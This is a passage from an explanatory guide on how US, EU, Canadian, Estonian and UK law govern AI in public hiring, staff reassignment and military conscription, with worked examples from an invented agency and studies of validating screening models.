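The hardest part is deciding whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision. OPM calls its approach to this question "functional, not formal", meaning that the agency has to identify what actually justified the decision. The output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the justification then comes from that review. If the official merely approves the output, it is a principal basis regardless of who signed the decision.

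An official might reject an applicant for one of the invented clerk jobs, which require two years of casework. If the official writes "page 2 of the résumé shows 14 months of casework", the rejection is based on the résumé, even if a model pointed to page 2. But if the official writes "rated weak on experience" because the model did, it is based on the model's rating.

Even when a use of AI is found not to be high-impact, agencies must still show that their selection criteria relate to the job, apply the legal preference for veterans, make the process accessible to disabled applicants, protect personal data, keep auditable records and preserve any existing way to have a rejection reconsidered. Discrimination law still applies, although the federal government has stepped back from enforcing its rules on disparate impact.

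### Classifying four uses

Drafting a job notice is the easiest of the four to classify. OPM considers it typically not high-impact, provided that an official reviews and revises the draft before adopting it. If the model added "perfect command of the majority language" to the invented agency's notice and nobody checked whether clerks need it, every later rejection on that ground would rest on a requirement the model had added. OPM therefore wants staff to validate AI-drafted qualification requirements against the duties of the post, and it treats the use as high-impact if they do not validate the requirements and document that they did.

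Summarising applications is a form of screening, so it is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact. OPM thinks it typically falls outside the definition if the summary points to the documents it draws on and the official considers the whole application and justifies the decision from it. The result must also be one the official would have reached from the documents alone. If officials in practice approve summaries without looking at the record, the agency must treat the use as high-impact.

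These strict conditions remove much of the reason for buying the tool. Reading the 1,200 hypothetical applications at ten minutes each takes 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's time. Reading summaries at two minutes each takes 40 hours. Nearly all of the 160 hours saved come from not reading the full applications, but reading them is what keeps the summaries out of the high-impact category. Software that only highlights the résumé lines relevant to each requirement avoids this problem, because the official still reads the résumé, only faster.

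In September 2026 US officials told CBS News (*AI interviews rolling out for some federal government hires, sources say*) that AI agents would interview applicants to the Tech Force, a scheme that brings technologists into government for two years, as part of a pilot. The agents ask standard questions, then record and summarise the answers for hiring managers. Managers who listen to the recordings have an independent basis for their decisions. If they read only the summaries, they have no such basis, and the use would be high-impact under OPM's own test, though the exemption for pilots might still cover it.

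The memo's strictest rules are for scoring. Federal agencies score applicants against a crediting plan, a guide that the agency adopts in advance to set how many points each kind of experience or skill earns. OPM doesn't consider AI scoring high-impact if an official can trace each score to the plan and the applicant's own answers, and can confirm that the plan yields that score. If the official can't, the score is likely a principal basis for the decision "whether or not a human official certifies the result."

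A language model that reads an application and returns 74 out of 100 fails this test, even if it adds a written explanation. A model that reports "14 months of casework, page 2" and leaves ordinary software to look up the points in the plan would pass. In intermediate cases, much depends on how specific the plan is. If it awards six points for one to two years of casework, an official can check a six in seconds. If it awards up to ten points for "communication skills", nobody can confirm that six was right rather than eight, whether a person or a model chose it.

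OPM's memo covers only hiring, not reassignment. The presumption in M-25-21 does cover reassignment, so an agency has to decide for itself whether a use is high-impact, and it usually will be. In hiring, an official can justify a choice by pointing to the notice, the stated requirements and the crediting plan, but a reassignment often has none of these. If the invented agency has to move eight of its 30 clerks to another town and a model picks them, the manager who signs probably has no reason for the choice except the model's output. Reading the eight files would not be enough, because the manager has to justify moving those eight rather than any of the other 22.

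### Whether the safeguards still reach anything

Critics of this reading say that it exempts the most influential tools. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, called the memo generally a positive step in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But he was troubled that AI could assess, summarise and recommend candidates, which obviously affects who gets the job, without being subject to the minimum practices. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said in the same article that it was often hard to tell whether AI was a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it was part of the decision.

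Langevin notes that the Biden-era memorandum had already used the phrase "principal basis" to define AI that affects people's rights. The change in 2026 was that the government's personnel agency explained in detail how a hiring tool can avoid counting as a principal basis.

OPM replies that agencies had been too timid. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, its chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that they were assuming any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. He blamed the incentives, because a personnel officer who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while others in the agency benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80, and applicants take other jobs while they wait. OPM also argues that its conditions ensure that a human's reasons support the decision, and it reminds agencies that they may use high-impact AI too.

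That last point supports the critics as much as OPM. If the label bans nothing and requires only testing, monitoring and a route of appeal, an agency loses little by accepting it. Still, the critics somewhat understate how demanding OPM's conditions are, because if an agency really met them, its officials would read every application.

Nobody outside the agency checks whether its officials review independently. The agency that wants the tool decides that itself, and a rejected applicant cannot enforce either memorandum in court. Under OPM's model form, an agency commits to reconsider if audits show that the review is not working as described. But a finding that a use is not high-impact also removes M-25-21's monitoring requirement, and none of the periodic checks in OPM's memo directly tests whether officials open the files. An agency that summarises or scores applications with a language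 model would do better to treat the use as high-impact from the start.

### The EU's AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, the rules for an AI system depend first on its intended use. Point 4 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. It also covers AI intended for decisions on working terms, promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating staff. This point applies to both public and private employers, but the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

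How much the AI contributes matters only for deciding whether an exception applies. A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task or merely prepares material for a human assessment. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. Software that sorts the 1,200 invented applications by date or checks that each includes a diploma could therefore be exempt, but a model that scores the candidates could not, even if officials review its scores carefully. It is less clear whether software that summarises applications could be exempt, because a summary can either extract information neutrally or evaluate the candidate.

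A public employer that uses a high-risk system will have to:

- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, follow the supplier's instructions, and keep the system's logs for at least six months;
- assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first use, setting out who will be affected, the likely harms, the human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, and send the results to the national supervisory authority;
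- register its use in an EU database, and refrain from using a system that the supplier should have registered there but didn't;
- inform workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants and staff when it helps to make decisions about them, after which they may have a right to an explanation.

Private employers generally have to meet the oversight and information duties too, but the assessment and the registration of use fall mainly on public bodies. Suppliers have heavier duties, including risk management, technical documentation and control of the data they use to train the system. A public body can become a supplier without intending to. If an agency uses a general-purpose chatbot that was not sold for recruitment to rank job candidates, the agency changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one and takes on the supplier's obligations.

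None of the duties in the list applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act and took effect on 27 July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on Annex III systems. The National Law Review confirms that employment is among the uses with the later date. The main reason for the delay is that the technical standards meant to show suppliers how to comply are late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026.

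Public bodies that start using a system early have even longer to comply. Article 111 of the amended Act, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, exempts high-risk systems already in service on the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An agency that begins scoring applicants in November 2027 could therefore continue for more than two and a half years without meeting these duties, while one that begins in January 2028 must comply from the first day. This gives agencies a reason to rush their least prepared systems into use. Systems that use language models may lose the exemption sooner, because moving to a new model could well count as a significant change.

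Some provisions already apply. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably rule out an AI interviewer that scores how nervous a candidate sounds. Employers must also take measures to help their staff understand the AI they use, though the 2026 changes softened this duty. The changes also gave organisations that use high-risk systems a legal basis, previously limited to suppliers, for processing sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. A public employer may therefore have lawful access to the data it needs to compare how a system treats different groups.

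### Automated decisions under data protection law

Until the end of 2027, the main EU limit on AI in civilian personnel decisions is therefore Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. A government employer will normally need such a law, because it can seldom rely on consent when an applicant who needs the job is hardly free to refuse.

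The word "solely" in Article 22 is difficult to interpret. If any human involvement took a decision out of Article 22, an employer could avoid the article by having someone click "approve". The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a version of this problem on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a private German credit agency. SCHUFA computes scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts, and sells them to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of the method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision and that it had only supplied a score.

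The Court disagreed, holding that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the lender would be unable to because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

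Both the Court in this ruling and OPM look beyond who formally makes the decision, but they look for different evidence. The Court considered how strongly the score influenced the outcome, while OPM considers whether the file contains a justification that stands without the AI. Suppose the model recommends rejecting 900 of the 1,200 invented applicants, and officials reject 895 of them, each time noting a reason from the résumé. Under OPM's test, those notes would probably keep the use out of the high-impact category. A European court would probably first ask why officials had departed from the model only five times in 900.

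A high rate of agreement does not prove that officials depended on the recommendations. If all 895 lacked a diploma that the law requires, any careful official would have rejected them. If the reasons were matters of judgement such as "limited initiative", a rate of 895 out of 900 would be much harder to explain, and officials might have come up with the reasons in their notes after seeing the recommendation. An agency therefore needs to keep both the reasons and the rate.

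The ruling applies less clearly to an agency that runs its own model. SCHUFA and the lender were separate organisations, and each could say that the other held the missing information. An agency with its own model has both the score and the file, which removes part of the Court's worry about a gap. A judge might then accept more readily that an official had made a real decision. Agencies would be unwise to count on this, because the Court also said that "decision" has a broad meaning in the GDPR.

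In the United States, an agency that uses AI as a principal basis for a decision must apply a set of safeguards but may continue using it. In the EU, a decision that falls under Article 22 is unlawful unless an exception applies, and the person concerned can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada comes closest to the line Friedler suggested. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019 and extended in 2023 to internal matters such as staffing, applies to technology that assists or replaces the judgement of the officials who make administrative decisions. It covers a summary that helps an official choose, so officials have little reason to argue about whether the summary was the main reason for the choice. The table below shows how the three sets of rules treat the four uses. The European column assumes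 that the rules for high-risk systems have started to apply.

| Use | US, on OPM's reading where it has one | EU AI Act | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a job notice | Usually not high-impact if an official revises and adopts the draft | Probably not high-risk | Probably outside, as it decides nothing about a person |
| Summarising applications | Not high-impact if an official reviews the whole record | High-risk if the summary evaluates the person | Covered |
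| Scoring candidates | High-impact unless an official can trace each score to the plan | High-risk | Covered |
| Reassigning staff | Presumed high-impact, with no guidance from OPM | High-risk if it relies on behaviour or personal traits, or affects working terms | Covered if it affects a person's rights or interests |

Canada's rules cover a wide range of systems, so it sorts them into four levels to avoid placing the same burden on every use. Before using a system, a department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the decision, the data, the people affected and the precautions. The answers produce a score, which sets the level, and the department publishes the results. The effects are small, brief and reversible at Level I, moderate and probably reversible at Level II, serious and hard to reverse at Level III, and very serious and irreversible at Level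 IV.

The obligations grow with the level. Outside experts must review systems from Level II upwards. A system may decide without a person's direct involvement at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level IV systems also need the Treasury Board's approval. A decision about one clerical job, when many similar jobs are open, might be rated Level II and a dismissal Level III, but the rating depends on the answers the department gives about its own project.

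A department that reports enough precautions has its score reduced by 15 percent, so a system that starts at 55 percent, just inside Level III, ends up in Level II. Level II does not require a human to make the final decision. Reporting precautions can therefore let a department drop the safeguard that matters most to a person about to lose a job. A public employer should keep a human decision on dismissals whatever the system's score.

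## Finding the rules for conscription and military postings

The invented agency's 1,200 clerk applicants have far more legal protection against a bad model than its 20,000 conscripts, because most laws on AI contain an exception for defence and courts tend to leave decisions about soldiers to the armed forces. But some of the exceptions are narrower than they first appear, and several ordinary laws still apply to a soldier's file.

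### The defence exclusion in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems in so far as they are sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exemption depends on the purpose the system serves, whatever type of body does the work, so it makes little difference that a conscription agency has civilian staff or answers to a civil ministry.

The Act's preamble deals with systems that have several purposes. If a defence ministry lends its software to the police, the police's use falls under the Act. A supplier that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must meet the Act's requirements, although the armed forces' own military use stays exempt. The exemption also applies if an army uses a chatbot made for offices for a military purpose.

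It is harder to say whether assigning conscripts is a military purpose. The best argument that it is comes from a 2003 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. Alexander Dory objected to military service because Germany conscripted only men, and EU law requires equal treatment of the sexes at work. The Court held that EU law did not apply to Germany's decision to rely partly on conscription, even though service delayed men's careers, because that decision was a choice of military organisation. Assigning conscripts to infantry or signals looks like part of the same choice.

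Someone arguing that the Act applies could cite a case the Court decided three years before Dory's. Tanja Kreil, who had trained in electronics, volunteered to maintain weapons for the German army, which rejected her because it barred women from armed posts. The Court ruled that EU equality law covered access to military posts and that so broad a ban broke it. On this view, Dory's case settles only whether a state may conscript and whom, and assigning conscripts to posts is closer to Kreil's case. The Court also held in 2020 that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. But when it extended EU working-time rules to soldiers on ordinary guard duty in 2021, it excluded operations and initial training, and much of a conscript's service is initial training.

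Assigning conscripts to military posts probably falls under the exclusion. A court is unlikely to settle the question soon, because the duties for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027.

The exclusion is much less likely to cover the rest of a conscription agency's work. Estonia's Defence Resources Agency, for example, also calls people up for alternative service. The *Military Service Act* (Riigikogu, 2012) defines this as service "of a non-military nature" for those who refuse to bear arms on religious or ethical grounds. A model that placed these objectors in hospitals, or one that ranked applicants for the agency's clerical jobs, would hardly have an exclusively military purpose.

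Even if the Act applies, it might not help the objectors much. Its strict duties apply only to the uses on its high-risk list, and the closest entry on that list concerns employment. Someone doing compulsory service is not obviously an employee or a job applicant, so an agency could argue that its system is not high-risk.

Employees of the armed forces are in a better position. In Norway, which follows much EU law without being an EU member, Frivold (2026), in *Kunstig intelligens og medbestemmelse*, told the defence members of a public-sector union to insist on a say in every risk and impact assessment. His checklist includes whether a system could treat groups differently and whether people can contest its decisions. He assumes that the Act's high-risk duties apply to defence workplaces. This is probably right for civilian staff but doubtful for soldiers.

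### Data protection and human rights law

The GDPR excludes activities that fall outside EU law, but its exclusions do not mention defence. The Court of Justice reads this exclusion narrowly, as covering national security and activities of the same kind. Conscription may be excluded if the reasoning in Dory's case also applies to the GDPR.

Where the GDPR applies, a state may restrict people's rights for the sake of defence, including the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. It must do so through legislation, and the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so an agency can't declare its own files exempt. The UK kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 has a broader exemption. A body may set aside many of the rules, including most individual rights, but only where defence purposes require it. A ministry would find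 it hard to show that defence requires it to conceal from a soldier that software ranked her for promotion.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. The drafters had little room to do otherwise, because the Council's 1949 founding statute, from which they took the wording, puts defence outside the organisation's remit. States may also exclude activities that protect national security, but only if those activities respect international human rights law. The defence exclusion has no such condition, although other treaties still bind the state.

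The most important of those treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1976 that it protects soldiers as well as civilians, while accepting that military life limits what soldiers can expect. The convention is not much use against an assignment, because it exempts military service from its ban on forced labour, and its main ban on discrimination applies only in connection with another convention right. Some states have accepted a protocol that removes this limit on the discrimination ban. In other states, a minority conscript whom the invented agency sent to the infantry would first have to show that the posting affected, say, his private life or his right to life.

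### Uniformed personnel under US policy

M-25-21 binds the military departments except where their AI is part of a national security system. Federal statute defines that term to include systems for intelligence, command and control, and weapons, as well as systems that are critical to military missions or hold classified information. However, the statute does not count a system as critical to a mission if it serves routine administrative purposes, such as personnel management.

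The Navy's Project Compass and the Army's tools for promotion boards therefore almost certainly come under M-25-21. A service could exempt a personnel system from the memo by holding the data in a classified system, which may be legitimate for a special forces unit but not for ordinary postings. It is less clear whether the memo's presumption about employment decisions applies to people in uniform, who are not employees in the usual sense. That may not matter much, since a model that is a principal basis for posting someone to a combat unit surely meets the memo's general definition of high-impact AI. Outsiders can't see how the services have categorised their tools, because the public inventory of federal AI leaves out defence.

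The Biden White House issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems in October 2024. It put AI that significantly influences the hiring, promotion, demotion or dismissal of federal personnel in its own category and required agencies to apply minimum safeguards to it. The framework accompanied a presidential memorandum that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 and three days later told officials to review everything done under it. Neither step expressly cancelled the framework, but its standing has been doubtful since, and a personnel office should not rely on it without written confirmation that it still applies.

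### Why American remedies are thin

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. It covers employees of the military departments, but federal appeals courts have read this to mean civilian employees only. A sailor who loses a promotion because of her race therefore cannot sue under Title VII, although a civilian mechanic on the same naval base could.

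Soldiers have had little more success with constitutional claims. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously refused to let five enlisted sailors seek damages from superiors who, they claimed, had given them worse duties and lower evaluations because of their race. The justices thought such suits would disrupt the relationship between soldiers and their commanders. Thirty years earlier the Court had remarked that "judges are not given the task of running the Army" when it declined to intervene in the duties the Army gave a drafted doctor.

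Courts sometimes order a service to follow the Constitution or its own regulations, usually after the soldier has tried every internal remedy. The main internal remedy is a board of civilians that can correct an error or injustice in a service record. But the law keeps an officer promotion board's deliberations confidential and bars their use as evidence in lawsuits. An officer who suspects that a model's score kept her from being promoted therefore has almost no way to find out how it affected the decision. The service's own record of how the board used the tool is more important to her than the right to sue.

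The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973, and restarting the draft would take an act of Congress. The Military Selective Service Act would govern a new draft. Under the Act, local boards classify men as available, deferred or exempt, and the armed forces assign those they take in. A man may appear before his local board in person, bring witnesses, and ask for written reasons if the board rejects his claim.

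A judge generally cannot review a man's draft classification until he has responded to an order to report for induction. If he refuses to serve, he risks up to five years in prison and can challenge the classification as a defence at his trial. Even then, the court may overturn it only if it had no basis in fact. In 1968 the Supreme Court allowed a divinity student to challenge his classification before induction because his board had plainly broken the statute, but that exception is narrow. If a future board denied a hardship deferment on a model's advice, the classification would probably stand as long as the file contained some evidence for the denial, however badly the model had weighed the rest.

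### Automatic draft registration

Men in the United States have until now had to register themselves for possible conscription. According to *Selective Service System wants to wargame the draft* (Peck, 2026), the Selective Service System will automatically register men aged 18 to 26 from 19 December 2026 under a proposed rule, using data from other federal databases.

In a request to suppliers for a "Readiness Simulation", the Selective Service System described its current methods as manual analysis, old models and outdated assumptions that do not reflect the present population. It wants software to run mobilisation scenarios and evaluate its staffing and resource needs (Wilkers, 2026, *Selective Service System seeks software to aid the military draft*).

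Neither project has a confirmed role for AI. Registration requires matching records, which ordinary software can do by comparing names, birth dates and identity numbers. The simulation would estimate how many people the agency could process, and would not decide anything about a particular man. A supplier might well offer machine learning for the simulation, and M-25-21 would then apply because the agency is civilian. The larger risk to individuals is a matching error. If the software confuses a man with someone else, or his records are years out of date, he may not learn of the mistake until an order has gone to the wrong address.

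### Estonia's statutes

Estonia long had no general law on automated decisions. Nyman-Metcalf, in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*, explains that this was deliberate. Each authority got its power to automate from the statute for its own field, and a 2019 study for the government advised against a single AI law because the issues were too varied.

Automated decisions were still regulated under that approach. Ivo Pilving, an Estonian Supreme Court judge, has described a case about environmental permits, which the state issued automatically by the tens of thousands each year, some within seconds. Several permits covered land in an area reserved as a green network, but nobody had programmed the software to consider that area's requirements. The Supreme Court declared those permits unlawful, holding that an automated decision has to follow the same principles as any other administrative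 act. By the same reasoning, a conscription agency could not defend an assignment on the ground that its software had no field for a fact the law requires officials to weigh.

In 2026 the Riigikogu passed a general framework after all, by 46 votes to seven. It amends the Administrative Procedure Act so that people learn why an authority reached an automated decision about them and how they can challenge it. The framework concerns decisions taken without direct human intervention, so it apparently would not cover the invented agency's system, whose recommendations an officer signs.

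The Military Service Act is unusually specific about the data that the conscription register may hold, which includes education, workplace, skills, religion, health, suitability, punishments and, where necessary, the number of minor children. The Act also requires the register to log how officials process the data. Parliament had to amend the Act so that the register could record conscripts' knowledge of Estonian from 1 January 2027, and the government then had to change the register's own rules. The explanatory note to that change, *Vabariigi Valitsuse 28. märtsi 2013. a määruse „Kaitseväekohustuslaste registri põhimäärus“ muutmine* (2026), sets out where the information will come from. The agency first looks up the language of a conscript's schooling. If that was not Estonian, or the record is unclear, it checks a second database for a language exam. The ministry expects the connection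 to cost 3,000 euros.

A language model that reads free text bypasses this kind of control. The invented agency's interviewers might never record a conscript's religion, but a note that he can't train on Saturdays would give the model much the same information. A list of database fields is therefore not enough to keep the Estonian kind of control, and an agency that wants to keep it has to limit what goes into the model.

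The Estonian language requirement also shows how a contested criterion can be argued over in public. About 20 percent of conscripts had started service with insufficient Estonian, according to ERR News' *Estonia excludes non-Estonian speakers from conscription call-up from 2026*. In November 2025 parliament voted not to call up anyone until he had reached B1, an intermediate level. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, who reviews whether laws are constitutional, agreed with a complaint that this was unequal treatment. The chancellor found that it gave an unjustified advantage to people with poor Estonian, who could avoid a duty others had to perform (Õiguskantsler, *Ajateenijate keelenõue*, 2025).

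The president refused to sign the law, and parliament replaced it. Under the new act, as the Riigikogu describes it, a conscript who fails the exam must take a state-funded course within a year and try again. Those who repeatedly stay away without good reason can lose their driving licence. People may still dislike the result, but everyone knew what the rule was and who had made it. If a model had given lower scores to conscripts who wrote poor Estonian, without a published rule, the chancellor would have had no text to review.

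Estonian law protects people much less when the state assigns them to wartime posts. The Defence Forces may move a soldier or reservist to a new wartime post without his consent. The Military Service Act also rules out the ordinary challenge procedure, in which the administration reconsiders its own decision, although a conscript can use that procedure to contest a medical assessment. The Act does not mention the courts in this context, and the constitution lets anyone whose rights are violated go to court, but a judge may be reluctant to question how the Defence Forces fill their wartime units.

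The bar on challenges is very probably still in force. An amending bill from November 2025, the Riigikogu's *Kaitseväeteenistuse seaduse muutmise ja sellega seonduvalt teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), did not change it, and a June 2026 order of the Defence Forces, Kaitsevägi's *Käskkirja muutmine „Volituste andmine ja teenistusalased juhised* (2026), still cited the neighbouring provision on who makes wartime appointments. But the official English translation covers the Act only up to 3 February 2026, and parliament has amended the Act more than once this year, so anyone with a real case should check the current Estonian text.

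### Defence ministries' own rules

Where legislation doesn't cover a decision, a ministry's internal policy may be the only rule. The UK has no conscription, but its armed forces still decide on promotions and postings. The Ministry of Defence's main AI policy is JSP 936, a 2024 directive on "dependable" AI. It applies the ministry's five ethical principles, which include reducing bias and harm and keeping people responsible, to AI across defence, not just in weapons. Project teams have to assess ethical risks, refer the more serious ones upwards, and work under a senior officer responsible for AI in their part of the ministry. The directive is general, so a promotion board would still have to work out what counts as a fair test of a ranking tool.

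British soldiers also have statutory protection that American soldiers lack. The Equality Act 2010 treats service in the armed forces as employment, with exceptions for age, disability and some posts where combat effectiveness is at stake. A soldier who suspects racial discrimination can go to an employment tribunal after making an internal complaint. The public sector equality duty at issue in the *Bridges* case also applies to the ministry and the armed forces, including their promotion tools.

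The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020, one of which was to take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Principles like these influence which systems a ministry buys and how it tests them. But the ministry interprets the principles itself and can change them without asking parliament or Congress, and a soldier cannot sue to enforce them. The British combination of internal policy and an enforceable statute is therefore much stronger than internal policy alone.

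### Duties to adopt where the law is silent

An agency covered by a defence exclusion can still choose to follow the civilian rules. The usual objection is secrecy, and some details should stay secret, such as how many specialists a unit lacks. An agency may also worry that conscripts who know the criteria will use them to avoid the infantry, but Norway and Denmark still fill their ranks even though researchers have published the weights in Norway's points system and Denmark holds its lottery in public. Criteria that conscripts can easily exploit, such as a statement of enthusiasm, are usually weak, so an agency has reason to replace them anyway.

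The agency should put its commitments in a published order, since a conscript can cite an order and an ombudsman can check it. It could commit to the following:

- State the legal power for the system, what it is for, and which documents and data it may read. Adding a new kind of data requires a new published decision.
- Keep alternative service and the agency's own staff under civilian law, with a separate system if necessary.
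- Apply the civilian safeguards for high-impact or high-risk AI to military assignments as well, and have a named official sign a written reason for any exception.
- Record which version of the model produced each recommendation and what was in the file at the time, and keep the record for as long as the conscript can be called back to service.
- Let conscripts ask for a review of an assignment even where the law bars a formal challenge, if possible before they report to their unit.
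- Give an outside body with security clearance access to the files and the results. Germany already has a suitable one in its parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces, whom any soldier may approach directly without going through a superior.

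## Checking that the system measures fitness for the role

Validity is the degree to which a score or recommendation reflects fitness for the role. An agency should test for it before testing for discrimination, because a tool can treat every group alike and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose the invented agency's model recommended infantry for conscripts with untidy school records. If untidy records were equally common in both language groups, the model would pick the same share of each, but the conscripts it picked would still have good reason to complain, because untidy records have nothing to do with fitness for the infantry.

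A tool that can't do the job may look fairer than one that can. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight free chatbots as résumé screeners. When he changed the names on the résumés of a finance manager and a personnel manager to suggest a different sex or ethnicity, the average scores from the fast version of Grok did not change. He then had each chatbot score candidates for a job in personnel management. Grok gave 92 to the personnel manager, 92 to the leader of a bank's call-centre team and 89 to the finance manager, while ChatGPT's fast version gave them 83, 61 and 24. Grok had seemed unbiased because it gave nearly everyone a high score.

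Grok had passed an easier check, in which each candidate applied for a job in their own field and the chatbot only had to tell strong candidates from weak ones. An agency that ran only this check could approve a model that recognises a good career but can't identify which job it suits. Such a model would be useless for assigning conscripts, because the agency has to match all 20,000 to suitable posts. The agency can test for this by having the model score the same file for infantry, signals and supply and seeing whether the scores differ sensibly. Webster used only three résumés and chatbots from mid-2025, so his results for particular products are out of date, but anyone can repeat the check in an afternoon.

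### Defining fitness

The agency must define fitness for a role before it can test whether a model measures it. For infantry, someone who knows the work lists the tasks soldiers do, such as marching with a heavy load, handling weapons safely and following spoken orders under stress. The agency turns each task into a criterion and names the evidence for it, such as a timed march at the examination. This lets the agency find criteria that only sound relevant. For example, infantry soldiers have to understand orders but don't have to write good essays, so school essay marks are the wrong evidence.

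The agency then chooses the outcome the scores should predict. Completing service is easy to count, but a conscript can complete it badly or leave early for family reasons. Commanders' ratings measure performance more directly, but they also reflect the commanders' likes and dislikes. With either measure, the agency has results only for the people it sent to the infantry, so it can't know how the others would have done there.

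*Machine Learning-Enabled Recommendations for the Air Force Officer Assignment System* (Calkins, Graham and colleagues, 2024) advised the US Air Force to make separate recommendations for an officer's development, performance and job satisfaction, partly because these are easier to build than a single "best match" score. Separate recommendations also make it possible to see when a posting would serve one of these aims at the expense of another. The Air Force would first have to collect some of the data, including how satisfied officers were with their posts and how satisfied units were with the officers.

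### Predicting what reviewers would decide

To train the algorithm that invites officers to compete for battalion command, the US Army used the easiest outcome to collect, the scores human reviewers had already given. According to DefenseScoop, Tom Malejko's team trained it on about 300,000 past evaluations, using the senior rater's written comments and the boxes in which two raters show how the officer compares with others. The algorithm is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions. The team chose it because it was about as accurate as more complex models and they could see why it gave a particular score.

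The algorithm scored 96.4 percent of evaluations within half a point of the human score. The team ran it and checked the list with the branches, and a general had the approved list in less than 18 hours. Reviewers had needed up to eight weeks. Army leaders made just over a dozen substitutions.

The 96.4 percent measures agreement with past reviewers, not whether officers with high scores make better commanders. If reviewers had overrated a certain style of writing, the algorithm would have learned to overrate it too. An average can also hide a failure in one branch. If a branch supplied 3 percent of the evaluations and the algorithm misjudged every one of them, the overall figure could still be 97 percent. The Army's algorithm failed in this way when it left out military intelligence officers, whose branch words its reports differently. A table of accuracy by branch might have revealed the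 problem before the invitations went out.

The team had left branch, race and sex out of the training data and kept them only to check the results for bias. Leaving out the branch stops the algorithm from favouring officers because they are in the infantry. But it may also have contributed to the error, because without that information the algorithm can't learn that a phrase is high praise in one branch and routine in another. According to MeriTalk, the algorithm later improved through retraining. The Army has to retrain it regularly anyway, because its units and their vocabulary change.

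When the team examined the largest disagreements between the algorithm and a reviewer, it sometimes found that the reviewer had missed something or had been too harsh. An agency that tests a model against past decisions should therefore read the files on which the model and the decisions differ, as well as count them.

The Army has since begun a pilot with promotion boards for sergeants. Its software checks whether soldiers meet prerequisites such as schooling and command experience, and it scores their evaluation reports. According to Task & Purpose, it ignores branches, ranks and names, so a name that suggests an ethnic group should not affect the score. The prerequisite check is easy to validate, because a soldier's record either shows a required course or doesn't. But the Army also aims to screen out uncompetitive soldiers, which means predicting what a board would decide, so this use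 needs the same kind of evidence as the officers' algorithm does. The Army needs further authority from Congress before it can use the system for officers' promotion boards.

### Predicting what people go on to do

An agency with good records can test a model's predictions against what people did after selection. *Predicting special forces dropout via explainable machine learning* (Huijzer, de Jonge and colleagues, 2024) studied 274 men on the selection course for the Dutch army's special forces, 196 of whom dropped out. During the first week the men took strength, speed and endurance tests and answered questionnaires about personality, motivation and coping. The researchers compared four kinds of model. They split the men into 12 groups, fitted each model to 11 of them and predicted the results of the group left out, then repeated this for every group, so every prediction was for men the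 model had not been fitted to.

Counting correct predictions would have been misleading, because a model that predicted that everyone would drop out would have been right 72 percent of the time. The researchers instead used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen dropout a higher risk than a randomly chosen graduate. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Their preferred model had an AUC of 0.70, so it ranked roughly three in ten pairs of dropouts and graduates in the wrong order. Its predictions may help an army plan how many men to admit, but they are a weak reason to turn a particular man away.

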